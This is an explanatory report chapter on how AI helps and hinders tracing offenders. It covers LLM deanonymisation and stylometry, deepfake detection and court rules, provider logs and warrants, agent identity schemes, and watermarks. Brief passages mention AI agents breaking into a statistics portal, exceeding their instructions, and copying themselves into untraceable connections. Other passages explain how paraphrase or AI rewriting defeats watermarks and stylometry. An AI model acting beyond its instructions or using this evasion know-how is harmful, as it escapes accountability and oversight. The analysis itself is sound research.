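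AI can help investigators identify who wrote a piece of code. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 identified programmers with 65% to 69% accuracy among more than 500 candidates, using only one code sample from each. That would help a detective who had only one old program by each suspect.

AI can also disguise who wrote a piece of code. Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alter code to fool a program that identifies authors, and found it difficult to keep the code working. Mistakes matter more in malware than in a written threat, because even a small one can stop the malware from running. Current models make fewer programming mistakes than these two older ones, so this obstacle has probably shrunk. If an AI model writes the malware from the start, a human programmer's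 habits may never get into the code.

### Finding people by what they write about

AI can also help investigators trace people through the content of their posts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models link pseudonymous accounts to real people or to other accounts. It reported recall, the share of findable people whom the program correctly identifies, and precision, the share of the program's answers that are right. A program that answers only when its confidence score is high will have high precision but may have low recall.

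In the first test, the researchers gave descriptions of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News to an AI agent with web access. They knew who the users were because all of them had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles, but they removed names and links from the descriptions first. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly (67% recall at 90% precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

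The agent also tried to identify scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published with some details removed to hide who they were. It tried 33 of the 125 interviews, and the researchers judged that it named nine scientists correctly and two wrongly. Not all of these matches could be confirmed.

For larger searches, Lermen and colleagues split the job into four steps. A model summarises what each account reveals about its owner, a search finds the most similar candidates, a second model picks the most likely one, and a final step estimates how confident to be in that match. The table shows the results when they required 99% precision.

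| Task | Candidates | Recall with AI | Recall with an older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match the same person's posts in different Reddit film communities | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match the same person's Reddit posts from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | about 33% | close to 0% |

The older method came from a well-known study that matched anonymous Netflix film ratings to public reviews. It needs structured data such as ratings, whereas language models can work from ordinary posts.

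People who revealed more were easier to find. In the film test, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. Being in a larger pool of accounts offered limited protection. When the Hacker News pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 accounts, recall at the same precision fell only from 68.3% to 55.2%.

These results probably overstate how many criminals such a search would find. Someone who links his forum account to his LinkedIn profile isn't trying to hide, and a person's posts on one site are likely to resemble each other more than his public posts resemble those on a secret account. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A search also can't find anyone outside the pool of candidates, and matching one pseudonym to another doesn't give investigators a name.

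### Who becomes harder to find

On this evidence, AI does more to expose people who write a lot under one name than to hide them. Rewriting posts with AI mainly removes style, but the new searches depend mostly on content. A forum member who mentions his city, his job and his favourite games over several years gives such a search many clues, even if AI polished every post. Rewriting also can't change posts that other people have already saved. For example, the leaked database of the forum Nulled contains messages from 2015 and 2016, before ChatGPT existed.

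Someone who sends a single ransom note or a batch of phishing emails benefits more from rewriting. Such messages contain little information about who wrote them, so investigators may have only style to compare. Removing that style helps the sender almost entirely by concealing his identity. But the gain over older methods is probably modest, since he could already copy someone else's note or use a ready-made script, and the fraud cases described earlier didn't depend on writing style.

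No study has yet run both tests on the accounts of known criminals. Doing so would show how many of them disclose enough to be found and how many use AI to rewrite what they post.

Cost may matter as much as accuracy. Lermen and colleagues say their programs use the same clues a skilled investigator would recognise, but find them much more cheaply. A police force that could never spare a detective for a $368 theft might be able to spend $4 on a search. Criminals can use the same methods to find victims or identify informants.

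### When a match is probably wrong

Even an accurate method can produce mostly false matches if it searches enough people. Suppose police compare an anonymous threat with writing by 100,000 people, one of whom wrote the threat. If the method recognises the true author 90% of the time and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else, it will produce about 100 false matches and at most one correct one.

On average, the search will return about 100 innocent people (0.1% of 99,999) and 0.9 guilty ones, so the chance that a given match is correct is 0.9 ÷ 100.9, or about 0.9%. A prosecutor who told a jury that the method is wrong only once in a thousand comparisons would be accurate but badly misleading.

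The same match is much more likely to identify the true author when other evidence has already narrowed the list of candidates. The table assumes that the author is among the candidates.

| Candidates | True author recognised | Innocent people matched | Chance that a match is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 90% | 0.1% | 98% |
| 20, after AI rewriting | 15% | 0.1% | 89% |
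| 20, after AI rewriting that makes people sound alike | 15% | 1% | 44% |

If bank records point to a household or an office, stylometry can help identify which person there wrote a message. In the third row, rewriting mostly makes the search fail to identify anyone. In the last row, it also makes innocent people look guilty, which could happen if AI gives everyone a similar style.

The author may not be among the candidates at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this, which in simpler notation is:

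precision = *πh* / (*πh* + *πw* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Here *π* is the share of searches in which the right person is in the pool. In those searches, *h* is how often the program names that person and *w* is how often it names someone else. In the remaining searches, *f* is how often it names anyone, which is always a mistake. *f* is an error rate for a whole search, whereas the 0.1% above is the rate for each comparison.

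The researchers report that the program could still achieve 9% recall at 90% precision if only one search in 10,000 had a correct answer to find. This estimate needs caution because it depends on the program having made no false matches, at that level of recall, when tested on about 5,000 profiles with no correct match. A single false match would have reduced precision to about 4%. Even zero false matches in 5,000 attempts is consistent with a true false-match rate as high as 0.06%, at which precision would be only about 1.5%.

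Police should treat a match from a large search as a lead, and can then look for evidence that doesn't depend on the writing, such as a payment or a login. Running a second program on the same texts adds less, because both programs may make the same mistake.

### Fake recordings

Deepfake detectors look for traces that a generator leaves in a file, such as unnatural textures or lip movements that don't fit the sound. Most learn these traces from collections of real and fake recordings. Software that identifies the generator works in much the same way, but learns to distinguish one tool's output from another's. Both can fail on a tool they weren't trained on, and when a messaging app compresses a video, it can erase the traces they need.

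Detectors have done much worse on fakes from the internet than on laboratory collections. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a 2025 study by Chandra and colleagues, collected material that people had encountered online in 2024. Leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower on its video, 48% lower on its audio and 45% lower on its images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Both fakes and detectors have changed since then, so the exact figures are out of date.

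How far a court can trust a detector also depends on how common fakes are. Suppose that 1% of the recordings offered to courts are fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes but wrongly flags 5% of real recordings. Out of 10,000 recordings, it would flag 90 fakes and 495 real ones, so only about 15% of the flagged recordings would be fake. A court that excluded every flagged recording would throw out far more real evidence than fake.

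*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which an informant gave the government convincing but fabricated audiovisual material, which led to a person's federal indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. The public record does not show that a forensic test exposed the material, and nobody has established that AI made it.

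### What courts require

American courts decide separately whether evidence is genuine and whether a method is reliable. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. Rule 702 sets a higher standard for expert testimony. The party offering the testimony must show that, more likely than not, it will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and applies reliable methods reliably. An expert who uses stylometry to identify who wrote a threat already has to meet that standard.

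The rules are less clear when no expert testifies. A police officer could run a program and print its answer without knowing how the program works. A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by holding AI output offered without an expert to the same reliability tests as expert testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes for the federal courts, revised the proposal in May after mixed public comments. The new version would normally require an expert to explain how the AI reached its answer, though in exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

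Under the committee's draft notes, judges would consider whether anyone has tested the system in circumstances similar to those of the case. This matters for stylometry, because a program that identifies 81.5% of bloggers from their original posts may identify only 15% after AI has rewritten the posts. Judges would also consider whether independent evaluators have tested the system and whether the other side has had enough information to challenge it.

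Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee decided in May to consult technology experts instead of advancing it, and according to the law firm Proskauer, the committee above it sent the rule back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. In early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Some lawyers had objected that there was not yet a problem to solve, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said courts were already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

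### Denying a real recording

The existence of deepfakes can help a guilty person who has never used AI. If police have a genuine recording of him demanding money, he can claim it is fake. Lawyers call this advantage the liar's dividend. The claim comes after police have identified him, so it could lower his chance of punishment without making him harder to trace.

Judges have rejected such claims when nothing supported them. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. In *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case that Kyla Lee describes in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026), the judge accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated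 police body-camera footage.

The American committee has drafted Rule 901(c) on the same principle and is holding it in reserve. Anyone who says that AI fabricated a piece of evidence would first have to offer enough proof for a reasonable person to agree. If they did, the other side would have to show that the evidence is more likely than not genuine.

Court challenges over deepfake evidence seem rare so far. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with one, although OpenAI and Meta have warned that such fakes could cause difficulties for courts. The survey can't show how many fakes went unchallenged, and it didn't cover jurors, who may doubt a genuine recording even if the defence never calls it a fake. Grossman, a speaker at a Thomson Reuters webinar, warned that telling jurors too much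 about deepfakes could make them question all evidence, while telling them nothing could leave them inspecting recordings for signs of fakery themselves.

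## Logs kept by AI providers and identifiers for agents

Stylometry can only estimate who wrote a threatening message. If the writer used a hosted model, its provider may have a record of the request and of the account and payment card used.

### What a provider can record

OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* divides user data into two kinds. Non-content data includes the user's name, email address, payment information and transaction history. Content data is what the user types or uploads and what the model returns. A provider can also record the time of each request and the network address it came from.

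When a model works as an agent, the provider's logs can include its tool calls, which are instructions to other software, such as a command to run or a web page to open. The provider's servers generate these calls and receive any results the user's software sends back, but the provider can't see anything else that happens on the user's computer.

Payment details and network addresses can lead investigators to a person, and prompts can show what that person wanted. Tool calls can tie an account to a crime, for example if the model issued a command at 14:03 and the victim's logs show the same command arriving at that moment.

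The name on an account may be false. Since July 2026, Anthropic has reserved the right to ask consumer users for government identification and biometric data. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* notes that the policy doesn't specify when Anthropic will ask for them and doesn't apply to business subscriptions.

### How long the records last

OpenAI keeps the chats on a personal account until the user deletes them, according to The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*. OpenAI and Anthropic say they usually erase deleted chats from their servers within 30 days.

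Providers can keep data longer after misuse. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for up to two years if its automated systems flag a chat as breaking its rules, and keeps the scores those systems assign for up to seven years, according to its *How long do you store my data?* OpenAI may keep deleted data from accounts it has banned.

An offender whose prompts look harmless can therefore have them erased within about a month, and many investigations take longer than that. OpenAI took 54 days to discover its agent's break-in at the Australian statistics portal. US police can ask a provider to preserve its records for 90 days, and for another 90 if necessary, while they apply for a warrant.

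Under an arrangement called zero data retention, AI providers don't store some business customers' prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* ended this for its most powerful models from 9 June 2026, requiring 30 days of storage on every platform that offered them. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months after those models launched, in response to complaints from business customers. By then, OpenAI had announced a system that checks for misuse without keeping prompts and outputs. Such a system may stop an attack in progress, but it leaves police with less to collect afterwards.

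### How police obtain them

In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that prompts and answers count as the contents of communications under the US Stored Communications Act. Police would then need a warrant to get them, which requires a judge to find probable cause. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* also requires a warrant for content, but only a subpoena for a name or payment details. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a vaguer policy that mentions "a subpoena, court order, or warrant" without linking each to a type of data.

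Requests from abroad can take longer. An Irish company provides OpenAI's services to users in most of Europe, and police from other countries generally have to send it requests through government channels. The 30-day retention period for deleted chats may end while they wait.

A request to OpenAI must also identify the account "unambiguously". A scam victim usually has only the message, so detectives must find out which company's model wrote it and then persuade that company to search its records for the text.

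Requests have grown quickly all the same. The table combines OpenAI's half-yearly reports with the latest figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

| Government requests to OpenAI | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests but only one of ten emergency requests. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* for the same period lists 22 requests for data, and the company met nine of them. These counts exclude US national security demands, which companies may report only in broad ranges.

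The totals are still small compared with the amount of crime. The FBI received about 11,200 complaints of AI-related fraud per half-year in 2025. OpenAI received 309 requests in the second half of that year, which would be only one for every 36 complaints even if all of them had concerned those frauds.

### What chat records have proved

The first publicly known federal warrant to OpenAI for a user's data became public in October 2025. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes how an undercover agent was chatting with the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers, including a question about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from Star Trek. Investigators then asked OpenAI for the name, address, payment data and other conversations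 of whoever had entered those prompts.

OpenAI sent a spreadsheet, but heise's *Precedent* explains that investigators did not need the ChatGPT data to identify the suspect, although the article's headline credits it with doing so. The man had already revealed in forum chats that he had lived in Germany for seven years and that his father had served in Afghanistan. He was identifiable from what he wrote, much as the people in the deanonymisation experiments were.

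*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes a Florida case in which a provider's records played a larger part, because OpenAI's report started the investigation and pointed police to a suspect. In May 2026, the FBI told local police that OpenAI had reported a user for repeatedly describing plans to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. Police used the information to find the woman and learned that the user, Darren Zhou, had been sending her anonymous texts. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

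This kind of detection depends on the company's judgement. OpenAI banned the account of the alleged Tumbler Ridge shooter in Canada but did not report the conversations to the authorities. Its chief executive later apologised for not reporting them.

More often, police already have a suspect and use the chats to show what he did or meant. Police in Missouri suspected a student, Ryan Schaefer, of damaging 17 parked cars, and he let them search his phone. Around the time of the damage, he had asked ChatGPT, "Is there any way they could know it was me". Officers arrested him based on his messages, and he later pleaded guilty. The FBI had also identified its suspect before it obtained his Grok prompts from xAI.

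Chats can matter even when the suspect writes them after the crime. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, asked Claude about possible defences after learning that he was under investigation for fraud. A federal judge in New York ruled in February 2026 that prosecutors could read the conversations, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to consult it. Crowell & Moring's *Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) also lists a Michigan ruling more favourable to users. The court in that case reasoned that ChatGPT is a tool and that giving it legal work is not like handing that work to an opponent.

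The trial of Jonathan Rinderknecht, whom prosecutors accused of starting what became the deadly 2025 Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, shows how chats can provide evidence of motive. An investigator reviewed thousands of his ChatGPT conversations, including complaints about wealth inequality, according to iNFOnews.ca's *Prosecutors paint Palisades Fire suspect as a premeditated arsonist in opening statements*. The chats could not place him at the scene, but location data did, as a commentator explained in ABC7's *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use*.

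The first jury could not agree on a verdict, with 10 jurors saying the suspect wasn't guilty, according to Associated Press' *10 jurors said Palisades Fire suspect isn't guilty* (2026). A second jury convicted him in November, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of sparking deadly Palisades Fire found guilty of arson* (2026). The outcomes don't show how much weight either jury gave to the chats.

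The Washington Post found chatbot logs in 12 court cases over two years, and in many of those cases the logs came from someone's phone or computer rather than from the AI company. Most of the suspects above confided in a chatbot but did not use it to carry out the crime. The intrusions that Anthropic reported are still the best evidence that providers' logs expose people who use AI to commit crimes.

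### Strength or secrecy

An offender can stay out of a provider's records in several ways. One is to use a stolen or resold account. The name and payment card belong to someone else, so a detective who looks no further will suspect the wrong person. The network addresses and prompts are still the offender's, so the account may help police once they realise that someone other than the named holder was using it.

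Offenders can also use a provider that publishes nothing about misuse, which Lee says is true of Chinese developers. Such a company may still keep logs, and its own government may be able to read them, so this protects offenders mainly from foreign police.

A privately run open-weight model leaves no provider record. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best hosted ones, and how much that matters to an offender depends on the job. It hardly matters to a romance fraudster, because even older models write convincing messages. The lag matters more to someone looking for unknown software flaws, but since it is only months long, he can soon do in private what hosted models do today. Hosted models were already doing most of the tactical work in an espionage campaign in September 2025.

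In the invented fraud used earlier, each successful attempt brings in $50,000, and punishment costs the offender $500,000. If 20% of attempts succeed with a hosted model and 18% with an open-weight model, the hosted model earns him $1,000 more per attempt. The open-weight model is then the better choice only if the provider's logs add more than 0.2 percentage points to his chance of punishment. If the gap narrows because the open-weight model's success rate rises to 19%, that threshold falls to 0.1 points.

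Police ask for logs so rarely that the added risk for an ordinary fraudster may be below either figure. This could explain why many hackers still use hosted models even though they know about the logs.

Running a model privately doesn't remove every trace either. The largest open-weight models need more computing power than most people own, and renting it creates an account and a payment record, though the rental company may never see the prompts. The software may also save conversations on the offender's computer, and police who seize it can read them as they read Schaefer's phone.

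### Tying agents to people

Provider logs help only after someone finds the right provider. Some researchers instead propose that each agent carry proof of who is responsible for it. *How to Count AIs* calls this "thin identity", which means connecting everything an AI does to an accountable human. The article compares it to the know-your-customer rules that banks follow.

An imagined case in the article shows why a model's name is not enough to identify who is responsible for an agent. A man lets an AI agent improve his home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. The records show that something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the connections, but nobody admits to running it, and some of the other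 agents no longer exist. The label identifies the product but not which of its many users was in charge.

Signed delegation is one way to supply the missing name. It relies on a digital signature, which a person makes with a secret key and anyone else can check with a matching public one. In outline:

1. A registrar checks a person's identity and links it to their public key.
2. The person signs a statement that sets out what the agent may do, how much it may spend and when its authority ends.
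3. The agent presents the statement to a bank or website, which checks the signature before acting on the request.
4. If the agent passes work to another agent, it signs a narrower statement, so that each step still leads back to the person.

A log of these steps is useful only if nobody can change it undetected. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its code no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The log's owner could still recalculate every later code, so someone independent needs to hold a recent one for comparison. Even then, the log cannot show that an entry was true when the agent wrote it or that the agent recorded everything it did.

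If an agent's secret key is copied along with its software, every copy can sign as the original. A thief who takes one copy can then commit crimes that seem to trace back to the owner, much like someone using a stolen AI account. Short-lived permissions and a separate key for each copy would limit the damage.

*How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI agents would run but identifiable humans would have to own. Any action taken with the company's digital certificate would be traceable to those owners, however many agents were involved, so there would be no need to count copies of an AI. The agent managing the company could give other agents limited permissions. A-corps are also meant to give AI agents themselves a reason to obey the law, since a company that pays damages loses resources its agents need. This second aim, which the article calls "thick identity",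 has little to do with finding a human offender.

Agent identifiers would have the same weaknesses as know-your-customer rules. A criminal could register under a synthetic identity or pay someone to be the named owner, as gangs already pay money mules. He could also use an agent with no identifier, so the scheme works only where others refuse to deal with such agents, as banks, online shops and job platforms could. An identifier would do little to stop or trace an agent that breaks into a server, because the agent gets in without the owner's consent.

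*How to Count AIs* accepts that voluntary adoption would not be enough. It suggests legal requirements at points that agents cannot easily avoid, such as access to American markets and computing power.

Sometimes there may be no owner to find. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They point to maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach, and suggest that courts could seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. This could compensate victims without identifying anyone. It would deter criminals much less than shipowners, because a ship is expensive to replace, while a criminal could run another copy of the agent and lose only the money the first one held.

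### Rules in force and in draft

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them will generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

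Neither group covers the tools that criminals mostly use. A general chatbot or coding agent is not high-risk just because someone could misuse it, and a fraudster running his own model will not keep logs for the authorities. The duties are better suited to working out why a lawful system caused harm, as in the cases where companies' own agents exceeded their instructions.

In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on how organisations could apply existing identity and authorisation standards to AI agents. The paper is an early, non-binding step to gather comments. Organisations that follow such standards could more easily tell their own agents from an intruder's, which would help them detect an intrusion even when the intruder stays anonymous.

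### The privacy objection

Logs and identifiers cover all users, although their purpose is to catch a few criminals. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed the content of 84 accounts in response to content requests. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about one account for every 9.5 million users. This suggests that police searches are rare, but also that almost everything in the logs concerns people nobody is investigating.

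Pfefferkorn's main worry is the reverse search, in which police start with a prompt and ask who typed it. To her, the first warrant to OpenAI seemed properly limited because it used long, distinctive answers to describe one account. A search for everyone who asked about a particular street address could identify an arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver. After Google began complying with similar requests to identify everyone near a given place, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States.

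Identity data matters most for tracing a person, but it has weaker protection than prompts. US agencies can demand basic subscriber details with administrative subpoenas, which don't need a judge's approval. The digital-rights group EFF reports that the immigration agency ICE sent nearly 500 such subpoenas to Meta, Google and Twitter from 2018 to 2020, and that it had to withdraw some others after users or companies resisted. A government could use a register of AI agents' owners in the same way to find its critics.

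Litigants as well as police can obtain logs. In November 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised chats to newspapers that were suing it over copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI objected that courts do not allow people suing Google to search the emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. Lermen and colleagues' experiment with edited interviews suggests that removing names may not fully protect the people in such chats.

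Collecting proof of identity creates the risk that biometric data will leak, and users can't change their faces the way they can change a leaked password. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that about 2,500 files linked to Persona, an identity-checking company, were accessible on a government-authorised system.

Limits on how long data is kept and who can see it can address some of these objections to logging. A provider could delete ordinary chats quickly and keep only flagged ones, though a mistaken flag would then leave an innocent user's chats exposed for longer. Courts can require each warrant to name one account, and OpenAI's policy is to notify users before disclosing their data unless the law forbids such notice. An agent's identifier could be a code that doesn't reveal its owner to websites, with the registrar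 keeping the owner's name private until a court orders its release.

Providers protect users' data most reliably by not storing it. A 2025 court order requiring OpenAI to preserve chats did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had not kept their prompts. Google likewise changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer broad location warrants. But a provider that keeps no prompts also cannot supply them when police have a narrow, well-founded warrant for a criminal's account.

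## Watermarks and content credentials

If AI left a mark in everything it produced, detectives who had only a scam message or picture could tell which provider to ask for logs. A mark could also warn the victim that a suitor's photograph is AI-generated.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every possible next token, then picks from the likelier ones partly at random. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a way to tilt those picks:

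1. A secret key and the preceding token determine a random split of the vocabulary into a "green" part and a "red" part. Each new token brings a new split.
2. The generator adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
3. Later, someone with the key recreates the splits and counts the green tokens in a text.

If green tokens make up half the vocabulary, a writer who doesn't know the key will use them about half the time. The detector measures how far a text departs from that:

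*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

Here *T* is the number of tokens checked, *g* is the number of green ones, and *z* is the excess in standard deviations. Some systems use a green share *γ* other than one half. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) gives the general formula, *z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)).

Suppose a message has 200 tokens and 130 of them are green. Then *z* is 30 ÷ 7.07, or 4.2, and about one unmarked text in 100,000 would score that high. At the 2023 paper's example threshold of 4, about three unmarked texts in 100,000 would be wrongly flagged.

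If someone rewords the second half of the message, the first 100 tokens still include 65 green ones, but the new 100 include only about 50. That lowers *g* to 115 and *z* to 2.1, a score that about one in 60 unmarked texts would reach. Changes scattered through the message weaken the watermark more, because each split depends on the token before it. If a random half of the tokens change, only a quarter of the neighbouring pairs stay intact, and *z* falls to about 1.1, which about one in seven unmarked texts would reach.

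Watermarks are also harder to detect in short messages. A 50-token text with the same 65% share of green tokens scores only 2.1, and a text needs about 180 tokens to reach 4. Many scam messages are shorter than that. Marking is also most likely to harm the quality of very short texts, and the drafters of the European Union's code on marking set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

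A text watermark also requires that the model have more than one sensible way to continue. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "2 + 2 =", which has only one. Computer code leaves fewer choices than ordinary prose, so watermarks will probably give investigators little help in tracing malware.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. A language model normally uses a random number to choose between suitable words. SynthID-Text replaces that number with one derived from a key and the last few words, rather than favouring a fixed half of the vocabulary at each step. Someone with the key can check whether a text's words match the choices the key would have produced. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark now covers Claude models from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, though some older models may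 not apply it reliably under unusual settings. Police forces are among the organisations that can apply to use the detector.

Outsiders without the key have trouble telling whether a model watermarks its text. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tried a published test in ten configurations on a Claude model that Anthropic said was watermarked, and the test never found the watermark. A redesigned test found a pattern, but the result was inconclusive under rules set in advance. Investigators who want a reliable answer therefore need the provider's cooperation.

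### Marks inside pictures

Google marks its AI-generated images with a system called SynthID-Image. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes it in outline. One neural network makes small changes to the pixels of a finished picture, and another learns to recognise those changes even after someone has cropped or compressed the picture. Google had applied the system to more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025.

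An image watermark can also carry a message, called a payload. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners holds 136 bits, easily enough to give every AI account its own number. Gowal and colleagues mainly discuss using the payload to tell apart generative models and the companies that use them. A provider that wanted to make its users traceable could put an account number there instead, but anyone able to read the payload could then link a harmless picture to the account that made it.

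Reading the payload is harder than detecting the watermark. After common edits, the partner version recovered 99.59% of individual bits. If errors struck each bit independently, all 136 bits in the payload would be right only 57% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in badly damaged pictures and a provider can repeat information in the payload so that software can correct some errors.

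### Signed records attached to files

Content credentials don't hide anything in the picture. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. In outline:

1. A camera or program writes statements about a file, such as what made it and how someone edited it.
2. It calculates a short code from the file's contents.
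3. It signs the statements and the code with a secret key, and attaches a certificate showing whose key it is.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature and recalculates the code. If someone has altered the protected part of the file, the codes won't match.

A content credential's signature shows who vouched for its statements, but the statements may still be false. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that a valid credential can describe an AI picture as a person's work. The standard does not require anyone to disclose that AI was involved.

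A missing credential does not indicate where a file came from. C2PA acknowledges that the standard does not prevent someone from removing the whole record, and this often happens by accident. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove it.

### From a mark to a person

| Mark | What finding it shows | How it could lead to a person |
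|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | A particular provider's model probably wrote, edited or translated the text | The provider matches the text to an account |
| Image watermark | A participating company's tool probably made or altered the picture | The provider matches the picture to an account, or reads an account number in the payload |
| Content credential | The holder of a certain key signed this history of the file | The signer chose to record an identity |

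Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing about the user, the user's organisation or the chat. To trace a text to a user, Anthropic would therefore have to search its records for the text, and it might already have erased the chat. For pictures, a provider can store a compact numerical description of each one it generates and look for the closest match. Gowal and colleagues considered this method but warn that false matches increase as the collection grows, so the provider has to limit how long it keeps the descriptions. Even a correct match identifies an account rather than a person.

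A genuine watermark can also mislead investigators. Claude marks its translations because it chooses every word in them. If a fraud victim in Lyon asks Claude to translate an English message that the fraudster wrote without AI, the French version will carry Claude's watermark. A detective who tests the translation instead of the original might wrongly conclude that the fraudster used AI.

In most frauds, a watermark or content credential would do more to stop the deception than to trace the offender. A woman who learns from one that her suitor's photograph came from an image generator may stop sending money, whether or not anyone finds out who he is. In the earlier model, this lowers *s*, the fraud's chance of success, but barely changes *p*, the chance of punishment.

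### How much AI output carries a mark

Until recently, most image generators didn't mark their output properly. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used generators and found that 38% had adequate watermarking and 8% had adequate deepfake labelling. These figures count every generator equally, although a few popular services make a large share of the pictures.

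Several large companies have since adopted marks. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners on SynthID. ElevenLabs is relevant to fraud because it makes synthetic voices. The EBU, a broadcasters' association, reports that anyone can now upload an image or video to Google's Gemini and ask whether AI made it. OpenAI released its own checking tool in 2026.

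Social networks often fail to show users the marks. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, then posted them on five platforms that had promised to label AI content.

| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about 33% |
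| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit, which used 516 posts and appeared in October 2025. Meta did not seem to attach credentials to pictures from its own AI site, so some failures began with the generator. The IPTC, a standards body for news media, noted that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube had correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools, so high labelling rates are possible when the generator and the platform both follow the standard. But the audit used posts with their marks intact, as an honest user's would be. Fraudsters may remove the marks, so their posts would probably receive fewer labels.

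### Editing, removal and forgery

The best image watermarks survive ordinary editing well. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 common changes, such as cropping, filters and compression, to 10,000 pictures marked with the partner version of SynthID. The detector still found 99.98% of the marks, at a setting meant to keep false alarms to about one in 1,000. Detection rates for seven rival watermarks ranged from about 66% to 91%. Google was testing its own product, and none of the 30 changes was a determined attempt to defeat it.

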